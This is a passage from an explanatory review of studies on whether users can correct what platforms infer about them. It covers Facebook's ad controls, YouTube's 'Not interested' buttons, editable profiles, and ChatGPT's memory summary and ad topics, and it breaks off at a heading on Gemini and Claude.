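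The study's design also made it harder for the control to work. Many participants had seen no ads on their topic in the first round, including 79 of the 91 in the weight group. The researchers asked these people to visit the websites of advertisers such as Pampers or WeightWatchers, which carried Meta's tracking code. The visits probably explain why weight ads increased even among people who had asked for fewer. Castleman and Korolova argue that browsing shouldn't weaken the control, and Facebook did not tell users in its help text to change their browsing.

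The control may also have worked better for some people than for others. Among those who marked "See less" for parenting, the average score rose from 15.5% to 18.3% for women aged 25 to 45, whom the researchers had singled out in advance as the most likely to be new parents. For everyone else, it fell from 18.7% to 4.1%. The difference passed the researchers' threshold after correction (p = 0.085), but it comes from only 46 people, and they found nothing similar for weight. If the difference is real, someone like Ruth could have trouble getting rid of nappy ads because of her age and gender.

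The study separately examined what Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" messages left out, using local ads such as those for a nearby clinic or an event in a named town. For 67% of these ads, the message gave only generic criteria such as age, gender, language, or living in the United States. The message named an interest for another 17% and mentioned activity, such as a visit to the advertiser's website, for 16%.

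The messages were just as unhelpful for the ads people had tried to avoid. The researchers examined 222 ads about parenting or weight from the final round, and most of the messages were again generic. A person who had asked for fewer parenting ads and still received one would typically learn that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States. She can't act on that information, because no setting changes her age or country.

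### Why removing an interest may not remove the ads

Castleman and Korolova's explanation is that many ads now skip the step that the control affects. Facebook promised in its help text that after someone marks "See less", "advertisers can't target you based on an interest in it". That works if advertisers choose audiences by naming interests. But a few months after updating the control in 2022, Meta launched Advantage+ targeting, which doesn't need advertisers to name interests.

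Suppose Ruth marks "See less" for parenting. A nappy brand that selects the interest "Parenting" can no longer reach her through that interest. A second brand selects no interests and lets Advantage+ choose the audience. Advantage+ still picks Ruth because of her browsing, so her correction doesn't stop that brand's ad.

This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Facebook does not reveal which ads use Advantage+, so the researchers treated generic messages as a sign of it. An ad could also carry a generic message because the advertiser deliberately chose a broad audience, or because the message omits criteria the advertiser did set, as Facebook's messages did in the experiments by Andreou and colleagues. A more direct test would be to buy two ads for the same product, one aimed at an interest and one with automated targeting, and compare how often each reaches people who have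 marked "See less".

Even if the explanation is right, Facebook could still offer such a control with automated targeting. It could check what each ad is about before showing it and hold back those on an unwanted topic, however the system had chosen the audience. Facebook promised in its help text that people would see fewer ads about the topic, and such a filter would achieve that more reliably than blocking one method of targeting.

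### Two studies of YouTube's buttons

YouTube offers several ways to reject a video, and two studies from 2022 reached very different conclusions about them. The first, *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension made by Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox. According to Screen Rant, the data covered December 2021 to June 2022.

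The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. According to *Meager and inadequate*, the quantitative chapter of Mozilla's report, the button sent YouTube a different signal for each of four randomly assigned groups: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", or a removal from the watch history. For a fifth group it sent nothing, which showed what YouTube would have recommended without any feedback.

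The researchers paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended afterwards. Research assistants judged about 40,000 of these pairs, deciding whether the two videos were too similar, and a model trained on their judgments estimated the rest. By the model's estimate, about 2.3% of later recommendations were too similar to the rejected video when YouTube received no feedback.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used test accounts instead. In August 2022, each account played 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, criticism of religion by atheists, the US political left, or the US political right. Afterwards, 20–37% of the accounts' homepage recommendations were about the assigned topic, depending on the topic.

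Each account then repeated one method 40 times to try to remove the topic. For example, an account assigned to "Not interested" loaded the homepage, clicked that button on the first video from a listed channel on the topic, and refreshed the page. If no such video appeared, it only refreshed.

| Method | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in homepage recommendations on the topic (Liu and colleagues) |
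|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |

The two studies found similar results for "Don't recommend channel" but opposite results for "Not interested", which was the worst method in one and the best in the other. Different baselines don't fully explain the difference. Liu and colleagues compared each account with its own earlier homepage, but comparing it with the accounts that did nothing gives almost the same result. Those accounts ended with about 34% of their homepage on the topic, while the "Not interested" accounts ended with 3.5%.

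### Why the results differ

The most likely reason is repetition. The test accounts could click "Not interested" up to 40 times on a single topic, while Mozilla measured what happened after a volunteer rejected a particular video, whether or not they had rejected others like it. If each click removed only 5% of the remaining videos on a topic, 40 clicks would remove 87% of the videos on that topic.

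Repetition could also explain why the studies agree that "Don't recommend channel" mostly worked. One click is enough to block a channel, and more clicks only block more channels. In Liu's study, accounts that used the button saw almost nothing more from the channels they had rejected, but 16–24% of their homepage still came from other channels on the same topic. In Mozilla's study, the share of recommendations from a rejected video's channel was about 0.4% without feedback and 0.1% with the button.

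The studies also defined unwanted videos differently. Liu and colleagues counted any video from a channel on the assigned topic, while Mozilla counted only videos that closely resembled the rejected one. Close matches often come from the same channel, as several of Mozilla's published examples do, which could make the channel button look more effective. But that button was still the most effective when Mozilla looked only at pairs of videos from different channels, so the definition can't explain the whole difference.

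Real users also behave less consistently than test accounts. A volunteer might reject a horror clip and watch another one the next evening, or use YouTube's own buttons as well as Mozilla's. Many volunteers presumably had years of viewing history, while the test accounts had 40 videos, nearly all on the topic they then rejected. Recommendations should be easier to change when they reflect an interest that began a few hours earlier. These differences probably reduced the measured effect of every button in Mozilla's study, but they don't explain why the reduction was so much larger for "Not interested" than for the channel button.

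The effect of corrections also depended on where the recommendations appeared. In Liu's study, none of the methods significantly reduced unwanted recommendations beside a video that was playing. Mozilla also found the controls slightly less effective there than on the homepage, and its overall figures combine the two places. Liu and colleagues suggest that the current video influences these recommendations more than anything the person did earlier. If Ruth opens a pram review, YouTube will probably suggest more pram reviews beside it, however many she has rejected.

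The length of the studies probably explains little of the difference in their results. Liu and colleagues measured the effect within hours, while Mozilla followed people for months. Mozilla found that the effect of feedback did not change significantly over time, although one participant complained that unwanted videos always came back eventually.

Ordinary users' experiences seem to have been closer to those of Mozilla's volunteers. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, US adults who had used the buttons against unwanted videos rated the effectiveness of "Don't recommend channel" at 4.1 out of 5 and "Not interested" at 3.4. Mozilla's numbers are therefore the better guide to what a typical click achieves, while the test accounts show what a very persistent person could achieve on the homepage.

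YouTube disputed Mozilla's report, saying in a statement quoted by 9to5Google that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. This policy is reasonable for political news, since someone who rejects one video about an election may well want to see others. It makes less sense for someone who keeps rejecting videos of war injuries. Users also can't tell from the words "Not interested" whether YouTube will apply their click to the video, the channel or the subject.

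### When editing a profile helps and when it harms

The buttons on YouTube and Facebook let people react to a topic or a video. Some experimental systems let them edit the profile itself, with mixed results.

In Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues' *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (2007), ten graduate students researched two news topics, school shootings and contaminated food, on a personalised news site. The site kept a list of keywords from the articles each student had read and used it to rank new ones. For one topic, the student could see the keywords, remove them and add others, and the ranking updated immediately. For the other, the site hid the list.

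The students did worse with the editable version. Of the articles they collected for their reports, 75% were relevant, compared with 87% when they couldn't edit. They also covered fewer of the main events, 60% instead of 75% for the food topic and 71% instead of 78% for the shootings. One student removed 15 keywords and added one, and on average 30% of that student's top 20 recommendations were relevant, compared with 94% and 100% for the two students who changed nothing.

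Ahn and colleagues estimate that removing a keyword did about four times as much harm as adding one. This is weak evidence, because it comes from fitting a line to data from five people per topic. Bad recommendations may also have led people to edit more, rather than the other way around. The overall difference between the two versions is stronger evidence, because the students used them for randomly assigned topics.

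One possible reason, the researchers suspect, is that some edits were attempts to push down articles the students had already read, which the site often put at the top. Someone tired of reading about contaminated spinach might remove "spinach" and lose new reports as well. The students may also have been unable to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Waern (2004), as summarised by Ahn and colleagues, found that editing could improve a poor profile but typically harmed a good one. *NewsMe* (Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky, 2007), a study of another editable news profile, also concluded that people should edit with caution.

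These results suggest that a platform shouldn't assume every edit is an improvement, especially if a single word influences many recommendations. They don't mean that Ruth should leave "New Parents" on her page. She would be removing a false statement, while the students were mostly adjusting keywords from articles they had chosen to read.

Simpler controls have done better. Harper, Xu and colleagues (2015) let users of the film site MovieLens adjust how popular and how recent their recommended films were. Users rated the adjusted lists much more positively than the originals. *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations*, a summary by GroupLens, the research group that runs the site, reports that people found the new lists more helpful and a better fit for their tastes. Most wanted more popular films, but a minority wanted more obscure ones, so no single setting would have suited everyone.

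A popularity control is easier to use than a list of keywords because people can predict what it will do, and it can't remove a whole subject by accident. But Harper's study measured what people thought of lists they had just adjusted, and people may rate their own choices generously. Ahn's study was a stricter test because it compared the recommendations with independent judgments of relevance.

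A more recent MovieLens experiment, Sun, Wang and colleagues' *Co-Authoring the Self* (2025), gave each person a written profile they could edit. A language model summarised their recent favourites, long-term likes and long-term dislikes in three text boxes. Over eight weeks, 216 of 1,775 active users edited theirs. They kept nearly two-thirds of the sentences about their long-term likes, but deleted or completely rewrote more than half of those about their dislikes. One person wrote "Reality TV is garbage" in place of a sentence about disliking films with strong female characters.

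The researchers checked a sample of 100 sets of summaries and found that 98% agreed with the topics the system had extracted from people's ratings. But the ratings could be misleading. One user had rated films watched with other people, so the summary partly described those people's tastes.

None of the edits affected the films that MovieLens recommended. The system used the edits only when it next rewrote the summary, so the experiment can't show whether editing a written profile improves recommendations. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which written profiles made predictions about films and books more accurate in offline tests. That is encouraging, but offline tests use stored data, so they don't show whether people who edit their profiles would see the changes they want in their next recommendations.

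There is even less evidence about edits to commercial preference pages. In the study by Bashir and colleagues, the lists of people who said they had edited them were no more relevant than other people's. The researchers attributed this to people exaggerating their edits, editing only lightly, or getting new irrelevant entries from the platforms.

Light editing is a plausible explanation because Facebook's lists are so long. On an average list of 524 interests, of which perhaps 141 are strong, someone who removed 50 wrong entries would raise the share of strong interests only from 27% to 30%. They would have to remove 242 to reach half. Telling the explanations apart would require copies of the lists from before and after the edits, but Bashir and colleagues collected each list only once.

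### Four ways a correction can fail

Suppose Ruth removes "New Parents" from her preference page and sees a nappy ad the next day. At least four different failures could cause this.

| What went wrong | What happened in Ruth's case | How she or a researcher could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The label is gone but its source remains | The platform still has the record of her visits to pram shops | Delete the browsing record too and see whether the ads stop |
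| The system inferred it again | She looked at another pram, and the label came back | Check the page again after a few days |
| Another component ignored the correction | The ad system never used the label to choose her | Buy ads with and without the label as a criterion |
| The control only hid something | The page stopped displaying the label, but advertisers can still select it | Buy an ad aimed at the label and see whether it reaches her |

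The studies contain likely examples of most of these. On YouTube, removing watched videos from the history deleted the source, and this worked better for the test accounts than every method except "Not interested". Bashir and colleagues suspected that the platforms had added new entries. That would be close to repeated inference, although the platforms may have added different wrong interests rather than restoring the old ones. The MovieLens experiment tried to prevent this problem by giving the model a person's edits whenever it rewrote the summary.

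MovieLens is also the clearest case of a component that did not use corrections, because its designers kept the summary separate from the recommendations. Facebook's automated targeting may be another. YouTube's suggestions beside a video are probably a milder case, in which the system receives the correction but gives more weight to what is playing.

Hiding is harder to detect because the screen looks the same as it would if the correction had worked. A person who is tired of a particular ad may want only to hide it, and a button labelled "Hide ad" implies nothing more. Hiding becomes a failure when the person believes she has changed the system's model of her or its behaviour. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" could cause the same confusion.

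The failures need different remedies. A platform could deal with the first by offering to delete the underlying records along with the label. It could prevent repeated inference by storing Ruth's rejection of "New Parents", so that new evidence about prams doesn't restore the label, though this would mean keeping information about her. Fixing the other two would require every part of the system that chooses what she sees to check the stored rejection.

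### Controls that do nothing

A control can also satisfy people without working. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) tested this with an experimental social media feed whose settings either worked or behaved randomly. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. The researchers compared the random settings to placebos.

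Such a failure is hard to notice. If Ruth asks for fewer videos about babies and then sees two, she doesn't know whether she would have seen two or ten without asking. Participants in Vaccaro's study often blamed themselves when a setting didn't do what they expected, even if it was one of the random ones.

In the other experiments, people's satisfaction similarly did not match their results. Ahn's students rated their overall experience slightly higher with the editable news site, although they did worse with it and the difference in ratings was not significant. In an experiment with 129 people, Schaffer (2015) found that showing how recommendations would change as people edited their profiles made the edits more effective. The previews helped people find and remove the items responsible for bad recommendations, but they also made the recommendations seem more accurate regardless of how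 accurate they were.

Immediate feedback is therefore useful but doesn't guarantee a good result. The students in Ahn's study had it too and still made their recommendations worse. They could see that the list of articles had changed, but they couldn't easily see which relevant articles had disappeared.

This weakens user satisfaction as evidence that a platform's controls work, since people may just like having them. A low number of complaints is also weak evidence, because people who blame themselves when a setting does nothing are unlikely to report it. A platform could test a setting by making it inactive for a small random group, as Mozilla did with its button, and comparing what that group and other users are shown.

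## How did seeing an inferred profile affect people's beliefs and trust?

Many people felt uneasy when they saw what companies had inferred about them, but seeing such a profile for a week barely changed their attitudes to tracking. In several small studies, including one in which the output was random, people tended to believe a profile because a computer had produced it. Someone who accepts a wrong label has no reason to correct it.

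### Comfort with the list

In Hitlin and Rainie's Pew survey, which sent Facebook users to their ad-preference pages, 51% were uncomfortable with the company having made a list about them, 31% were somewhat comfortable and 5% were very comfortable. Discomfort was more common among people who thought their list was inaccurate (78%) than among those who thought it was accurate (48%).

Better inferences might make people more comfortable, but nearly half of those with an accurate list still disliked it. The causation could also run the other way, since people who resent the list may be less willing to call it accurate.

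Dolin, Weinshel and colleagues (2018) found in *Unpacking Perceptions of Data-Driven Inferences Underlying Online Targeting and Personalization* that comfort also depends on the topic. Weinshel, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Oh, the Places You've Been!*, extended that work to 1,124 of Google's advertising categories. They asked 470 online workers whether they would be comfortable with a company personalising their web experience based on a guess about their interest in a topic. A few topics were clearly sensitive or clearly harmless, but most fell in between. Each category received only about five ratings, so any single topic's position is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that a platform can't avoid discomfort just by hiding a short list of sensitive topics.

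### Vague explanations and exact ones

For *Communicating Algorithmic Process in Online Behavioral Advertising*, Eslami, Krishna Kumaran and colleagues (2018) interviewed 32 people from the San Francisco area for up to three hours each. Participants looked at ads on their own devices, read any attached explanations, and then opened their Facebook preference pages.

Most participants preferred explanations that named something specific, such as a website they had visited, over vague ones. Twenty found it confusing when a message said only something like that the ad matched their interests, based on browsing activity. Six suspected the advertisers of being vague on purpose. Seven found the vagueness itself creepy, partly because it left room for worse explanations, such as an advertiser reading their email.

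But a message could also be too specific. Four people were disturbed by explanations that included the exact products they had looked at. When participants wrote their own explanations, some left out things they knew had been part of the targeting. One man chose an audience like himself, young music fans with a certain income who rented their homes, but in his explanation he mentioned only youth and music. Another participant said, "I don't want to know that they know that information."

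People wanted honest reasons, but some preferred not to see the most sensitive ones, which are often the ones they would most need in order to object. A platform that chose its messages by how comfortable they made people could omit information similar to what Facebook's ad messages leave out.

In *Explanations as Mechanisms for Supporting Algorithmic Transparency* (2018), every explanation made participants more aware of how a system worked and helped them judge whether it was biased. The explanations were less useful for judging whether the system's output was correct.

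### A week of seeing the tracking

Most people in these studies saw a profile once, so surprise may partly explain their reactions. Weinshel and colleagues tested longer exposure by giving 425 people one of six versions of a browser extension for a week. The simplest version contained only general text about targeted advertising, while the fullest showed which companies had tracked the person, on which sites, and what interests those companies might have inferred. The researchers simulated the inferences with their own model because advertising companies don't reveal how they make theirs.

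More than 90% of the people with the full version were surprised by something, most often the number of trackers, while 73% of those with only the general text said nothing had surprised them. After the week, 71% of people with the full version said they were more likely to use private browsing than before.

Their attitudes changed much less. Across all versions, agreement changed significantly for only one of seven statements about tracking and targeted ads. The share of people who said they understood how companies decide which ads to show them rose from 70% to 83%. At the end of the week, 71% found it creepy for companies to track their browsing to show relevant ads, yet 40% were comfortable with companies guessing their interests from the websites they visited, and 45% were not.

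One possible reason is that participants were already very concerned about privacy when they joined, so their attitudes had little room to change. Their reported intentions are also weaker evidence than they seem. Intentions rose even among people who saw only the general text, perhaps because participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The full version raised intentions more than the text did, so the display probably had some effect, but the study did not measure whether anyone followed through.

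### When a disclosure helps or hurts an ad

Kim, Barasz and John, in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (2019), began by asking 149 people which of 30 targeting practices Facebook should use. People objected more to targeting based on data from other websites than on data from the site they were on, and more to targeting based on inferred traits than on traits they had stated themselves.

The researchers compare these objections to rules about gossip. A woman may tell two friends that she is trying to lose weight and still mind if one of them tells the other. She may also mind if a friend guesses it, even correctly.

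They then showed ads to several hundred people, with or without a message about the source of the data. The table gives the average interest, on a scale from 1 to 7, in visiting the advertiser's website and buying its products.

| Ad | No message | More acceptable source | Less acceptable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online bookshop | 3.87 | 3.56 (clicks on this site) | 2.83 (clicks on another site) |
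| Online art gallery | 2.96 | 3.10 (what you stated) | 2.52 (what we inferred) |

In both experiments, the less acceptable source significantly reduced interest, while the more acceptable one made no significant difference compared with no message. Expecting a worse match probably didn't cause the drop, because when the researchers asked separate groups how well such an ad would suit them, the source of the data made no significant difference to their answers.

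Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to people becoming more concerned about privacy than interested in personalisation. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the drop. They report the same estimate for the explanation, −0.17 with a standard error of 0.08, in three studies, which may be a copying error.

These results give companies a commercial reason to leave inferences out of their messages. The message most useful to Ruth, "we inferred that you are a new parent", would probably be the worst for the nappy brand. But the experiments showed the messages beside the ad, while real ones are usually behind a menu that few people open. The commercial cost in practice is therefore probably much smaller.

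Disclosure could also increase interest in an ad. Among 462 Facebook users, people whose ads came with more acceptable reasons were more interested in them, but only if they trusted Facebook at least moderately. The researchers did not assign the ads or the levels of trust, so other differences between people could explain this result.

They also ran randomised tests on the websites of two loyalty programmes, where they expected trust to be high. On one site, with 9,079 users, they changed the heading of a product list from "Recommended" to "Recommended based on your clicks on our site". The click rate on the products rose from 9% to 10%, and spending on them also rose. On the other site, with 1,862 users, the heading "Recommended based on what you've shared with us" raised the click rate from 8% to 12% but did not increase spending. Both headings described practices that people already found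 acceptable, so neither test shows that a trusted company can reveal its guesses about people without putting them off.

### How control can raise trust without changing the practice

A company can also make people more comfortable by giving them control over something else. *Social Networks, Personalized Advertising, and Privacy Controls* (Tucker, 2014) analysed a campaign by a charity that supported women's education in East Africa. The charity showed ads to 1.2 million Facebook users and randomly varied whether the text was generic or referred to information people had posted about themselves.

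Partway through the test, Facebook gave users more control over their personally identifiable information but did not change how advertisers used anonymous data to target ads. Tucker found that people were twice as likely to click on the personalised ads after the change. The increase was larger for ads that mentioned less commonly available private information.

Suppose Ruth lists an obscure cycling club on her profile and sees an ad that mentions it. She feels that a stranger has been reading her page. Then Facebook introduces a setting that lets her hide the club from strangers. The next time the ad appears, she finds it less intrusive, although the advertiser has reached her in the same way.

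Her new trust is reasonable if she was worried about strangers seeing her profile, because she can now prevent that. It is mistaken if she thinks the setting limits how advertisers target her. The number of clicks is the same in either case, so it can't show whether people understood what the setting controlled.

The cause is also somewhat uncertain, because Facebook changed the controls for everyone at once and Tucker could not compare people who had them with people who didn't. The generic ads help rule out a general increase in clicking, but something else that reassured people about privacy at the same time could have had a similar effect.

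Still, the result fits the finding that people were happier with a feed that had controls even when the controls behaved randomly. Tucker suggests that making people feel they have more control can be an effective strategy for ad-funded websites. Kim and colleagues warn that perceived control without meaningful control could mislead people.

### Believing a profile because a computer produced it

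Many people already believe that platforms can infer a lot about them. Hitlin and Rainie report that in a second Pew survey from 2018, 79% of US social media users thought platforms could easily work out their hobbies and interests, and 71% thought the same about their politics.

Warshaw, Matthews and colleagues (2015), in *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?*, studied how people react to a more intimate profile, a paragraph about their personality and values that a system wrote from the words in their Facebook or Twitter posts. According to Good Times' *You Are What You Post*, 17 of the 18 volunteers agreed that the profile had captured their personality. They could edit it but felt unqualified to change it much, because they trusted the "expert" algorithm. One participant said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am."

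The profiles may have been right, in which case there was little to edit. But people tend to accept vague personality descriptions that would fit almost anyone, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. The reporter from Good Times tried the system and was told, for example, "You are consistent; you enjoy familiar routines." Many people would agree with that whatever they had posted.

Random feedback is a better test of whether people defer to a system's assessment of them. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, a gauge moved between negative and positive. The researchers told them that an algorithm was assessing their writing, but the gauge moved at random after each word of more than four letters, with a slow drift in one direction.

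The median rating of the gauge's accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Some people tested the gauge and still believed it. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the gauge rise after each, and concluded that it associated those words with good feelings. Another explained a mismatch by writing, "I did not give it enough to work with."

This was a small pilot, and four of the 12 participants came from the researchers' own contacts and helped refine the system. The rating is also less surprising than it seems, because a gauge that can lean only two ways will be right about half the time by chance, and someone who has written about both good and bad events can find support for either reading. The excuses are more revealing than the rating because they show people explaining away evidence that the system was wrong.

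Eslami and colleagues saw people make similar excuses for Facebook's preference pages. Of their 32 participants, 23 tried to justify interests that didn't fit them. One man who had no interest in Minneapolis guessed that Facebook had listed it because he liked Prince, who came from the area. Seven people blamed themselves for giving Facebook too little information or the wrong kind.

But participants became less deferential as they found more mistakes, and 26 of them decided that the system was less perceptive than they had thought. One worked out that Facebook had listed "Kayaking" because of the travel app Kayak. The interviews took place in a single session, so it isn't clear whether this scepticism lasted. It may also depend on seeing many errors, since a long list that includes "Kayaking", "tears" and "Wednesdays" gives a reader more reason for doubt than a well-written paragraph with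 one mistake.

Explaining how a system works does not reliably fix this either. Springer and Whittaker (2018) later studied an emotion detector that really worked. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, they found that transparency made some people think the system was more accurate and others think it was less accurate.

The type of label probably explains much of the difference between these findings and the rating studies, in which people readily rejected many of their listed interests. People know whether they care about lawn mowers, but they are less sure whether they are conscientious or how negative their writing sounds. A label won't convince Ruth that she has a baby, but it might well convince her that she is an impulsive shopper.

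### Profiles that change how people see themselves

A label can also influence the trait it describes. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, tested this with ads that contained no explicit label. In one experiment with 188 students, described in Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*, people felt more environmentally conscious after seeing an ad for a "green" product, but only if they knew the advertiser had chosen them because of their browsing.

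The researchers' explanation is that people infer from such an ad what kind of person the advertiser thinks they are. The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too* compares this to a classic study in which people who were called charitable after donating became more likely to donate again. Across four studies, the ads shifted people's views of themselves to match the implied label. That shift affected their intention to buy the product and other behaviour related to the label.

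Summers and colleagues found the effect only when the label had a plausible connection to the person's earlier behaviour. This suggests that an absurd label will have little influence, but a false label can easily be plausible. If Ruth has bought two things on impulse this month, a page that labels her an impulsive shopper may persuade her more than one that labels her an accountant.

A participant in Weinshel's week-long study said they usually hated shopping but, after seeing it listed as their top interest, realised that they did a lot of it online. That may have been a real insight, because a browsing history can reveal habits that people overlook. But the label came from the researchers' rough model, and "Shopping" was one of the five topics it assigned most often. When people change their minds after reading a profile, we can't tell from their agreement alone whether they have learned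 something true or just accepted a guess.

### Why an unedited label may still be wrong

People leave wrong labels in place for many reasons, so a platform can't assume that a label is right because the person saw it and left it alone. Some people trust the system more than themselves. Others like the label, such as a 30-year-old woman in Eslami's study whom Facebook had classed as a baby boomer. She guessed that she had come across as business-oriented and mature, and was pleased. A man whom Facebook called a late adopter of technology was angry because he prided himself on having the newest devices. If people keep the wrong labels they like and delete the ones that offend them, the number of deletions will partly measure how insulting the labels are.

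Some people may also go along with a profile because they feel they have no real choice. Warshaw's volunteers disliked sharing their profiles in many situations, yet 10 of 17 did so in a mock job application. They worried that refusing would make them look as if they were hiding something.

Counting everyone who leaves a label in place as agreeing with it could greatly overstate its accuracy. Suppose 100 people open a page that labels them "impulsive shopper", and the label is wrong for 70 of them. If half of those 70 remove it and everyone else leaves it, the platform will count the remaining 65 people as agreeing and estimate that the label is 65% accurate, when it is 30% accurate. Also counting people who never opened the page as agreeing would make the estimate even worse.

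Pew asked people directly whether Facebook's labels were right, so it didn't have to interpret their silence. But respondents had just read Facebook's list when they judged it, and some may have deferred to it too much. This could be one more reason they rated whole lists so favourably, though we can't tell from the survey how much it contributed.

A platform could get better evidence by asking a random sample of people about a trait before showing them its guess. If it first asked Ruth whether she often bought things on impulse, her answer couldn't be influenced by a label she hadn't seen.

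## What do AI assistants show people about themselves?

ChatGPT and Google's Gemini now show people a written summary of what the assistant remembers about them, and let them correct it. ChatGPT also lists some of the sources behind a personalised answer and, for people who see ads, the topics it uses to choose those ads. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary and the list of sources can both be incomplete. No published study seems to have tested whether either company's summary is true, or whether correcting it works as people expect. The best audits examined an older version of ChatGPT's memory.

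### ChatGPT's move from a list to a summary

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, it worked as a list. If a user asked ChatGPT to remember that she was vegetarian, it added a line saying so, which she could later find and delete. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming" that also draws on a person's past chats. From then on, information that wasn't on the list could also influence an answer.

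In June 2026, OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory around this process. Its announcement, *Dreaming*, says the process combines information from many conversations and revises it over time. For example, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. People review the result on a memory summary page, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes as a prose profile split into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Some users can switch back to the old list.

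The new summary has a clear advantage over the old list, because entries on a list go out of date. But it shows people the stored information less directly. Each line on the old list was a stored memory, so deleting the line deleted the memory. The summary only describes the memories, so one sentence may condense several of them, and others may not appear.

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the summary "does not necessarily include every detail or source" that the memory can draw on. Those sources can include past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. The summary may omit details that are less relevant, are unsuitable for it, or come from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually.

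OpenAI doesn't define "unsuitable". If the word covers sensitive details, the summary could have the same gap as Google's old preference page, which left out health topics. A summary of stored memories also can't cover what the network infers about a person while it writes an answer.

### The Sources list under an answer

When ChatGPT uses personal context in an answer, a list called Sources may appear below it. This list is the closest thing an assistant has to a "why am I seeing this" message. It can include a past chat, a saved memory, a file, a connected email, or a custom instruction, which is a standing direction the user has written. Depending on the source, the user may be able to open it, delete it, or mark it as not relevant.

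OpenAI warns that "Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response", much as Facebook said in its ad messages that there might be other reasons. The warning is accurate, but readers can't tell from it whether a missing factor is trivial or the main one. Suppose Ruth asks for a restaurant and ChatGPT suggests three places with plenty of room for a pram. Sources lists a chat in which she mentioned her neighbourhood, but not the one about prams. Both chats shaped the answer, but she needs to see the one about prams to understand why ChatGPT suggested those places.

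Outsiders could test whether Sources lists the chats that affect ChatGPT's answers by using pairs of accounts that are identical except that one has the pram chat in its history. They would ask both accounts the same question many times, since ChatGPT's answers vary at random. If the accounts got systematically different restaurants and Sources never listed the pram chat, the list would be missing a chat that affected the answers. They could also delete a chat that Sources does list and check whether the answers change. If the answers didn't change, that would suggest the list includes a chat that had no effect.

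### What "Don't mention this again" leaves behind

People can correct ChatGPT's summary by typing a correction or by highlighting a passage and commenting on it. Some passages also have a "Don't mention this again" option. According to OpenAI, it reduces future references to the information but doesn't delete the original source. ChatGPT's other controls also leave some information in place.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves |
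|---|---|---|
| "Don't mention this again" | Reduces future references to the information | The chat, file or email the information came from |
| "Delete and turn off memory" | Erases whatever the summary displays and switches memory off | Past chats |
| Deleting a chat | Removes that chat as a source | Any separate saved memory made from it |
| Deleting a saved memory | Stops ChatGPT from using it to personalise answers | Mentions in past chats, and possibly logs for up to 30 days |
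| Disconnecting an app | Stops future access to the app | Past chats that used the app's content |

Suppose Ruth's summary includes the false statement that she is preparing for a baby. To remove it completely, she may have to correct the summary, delete any saved memory about it, the pram chat and a pram brochure she uploaded, and disconnect the email account that holds the receipt. If she chooses "Delete and turn off memory" instead and later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats still in her history, and the false statement could return even if she never mentions prams again.

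The name "Don't mention this again" is fairly accurate if it means ChatGPT will stop bringing something up. But ChatGPT could stop mentioning a fact and still use it, and OpenAI's help page describes the control in both ways. One passage describes fewer mentions, while another presents the control alongside telling ChatGPT not to use the information in future responses. Ruth might stop seeing "for your baby" and still get suggestions for family hotels. She would probably find that harder to notice than the original mistake.

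Some uses of context continue whatever she chooses. Turning memory off does not disable what OpenAI calls limited safety uses in rare, high-risk situations.

### ChatGPT's ad topics and "About this ad"

ChatGPT also has displays of the older kind. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, and by August it had launched them in five more countries, including the United Kingdom, Brazil and Japan. Only adults on the Free and Go plans see them. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats, and earlier interactions with ads, so someone researching recipes might see an ad for meal kits.

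These users have an ad controls page with a history of the ads they have seen and a list of topics "used to make ads more relevant". The page originally appeared with the heading "Interests", where OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* now has "Topics". It closely resembles the preference page Google launched in 2009. Each ad also has an "About this ad" menu option that explains why the person is seeing it.

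Two switches control the personalisation. "Past chats and memory" controls whether earlier chats and saved memories can influence which ads appear, and "Personalize ads" covers personalisation in general. With both off, the current conversation still influences the ads, so Ruth could see an ad for prams when she asks about prams.

She can also delete her ad data, which clears the history and the topics together. OpenAI does not describe a way to remove one topic and keep the rest, which Google's page allowed from the start. Deleting the data doesn't affect her chats, so if "Past chats and memory" is on, ChatGPT could presumably use the pram conversation to list the same topic again.

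ChatGPT shows the memory summary and the ad topics separately, and OpenAI doesn't say whether correcting one changes the other. It does say that viewing, clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory. Ruth may therefore have to correct the same mistake twice, once for the answers and once for the ads.

OpenAI does not allow ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics. This rule covers where ads appear, so it is unclear from the rule whether a health detail in someone's memory could help select an ad in a conversation about something else. OpenAI also predicts whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the times they use ChatGPT and the topics they discuss. Neither the memory help page nor the ad help page mentions a place where users can see this inference.

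### Gemini's and Claude's displays

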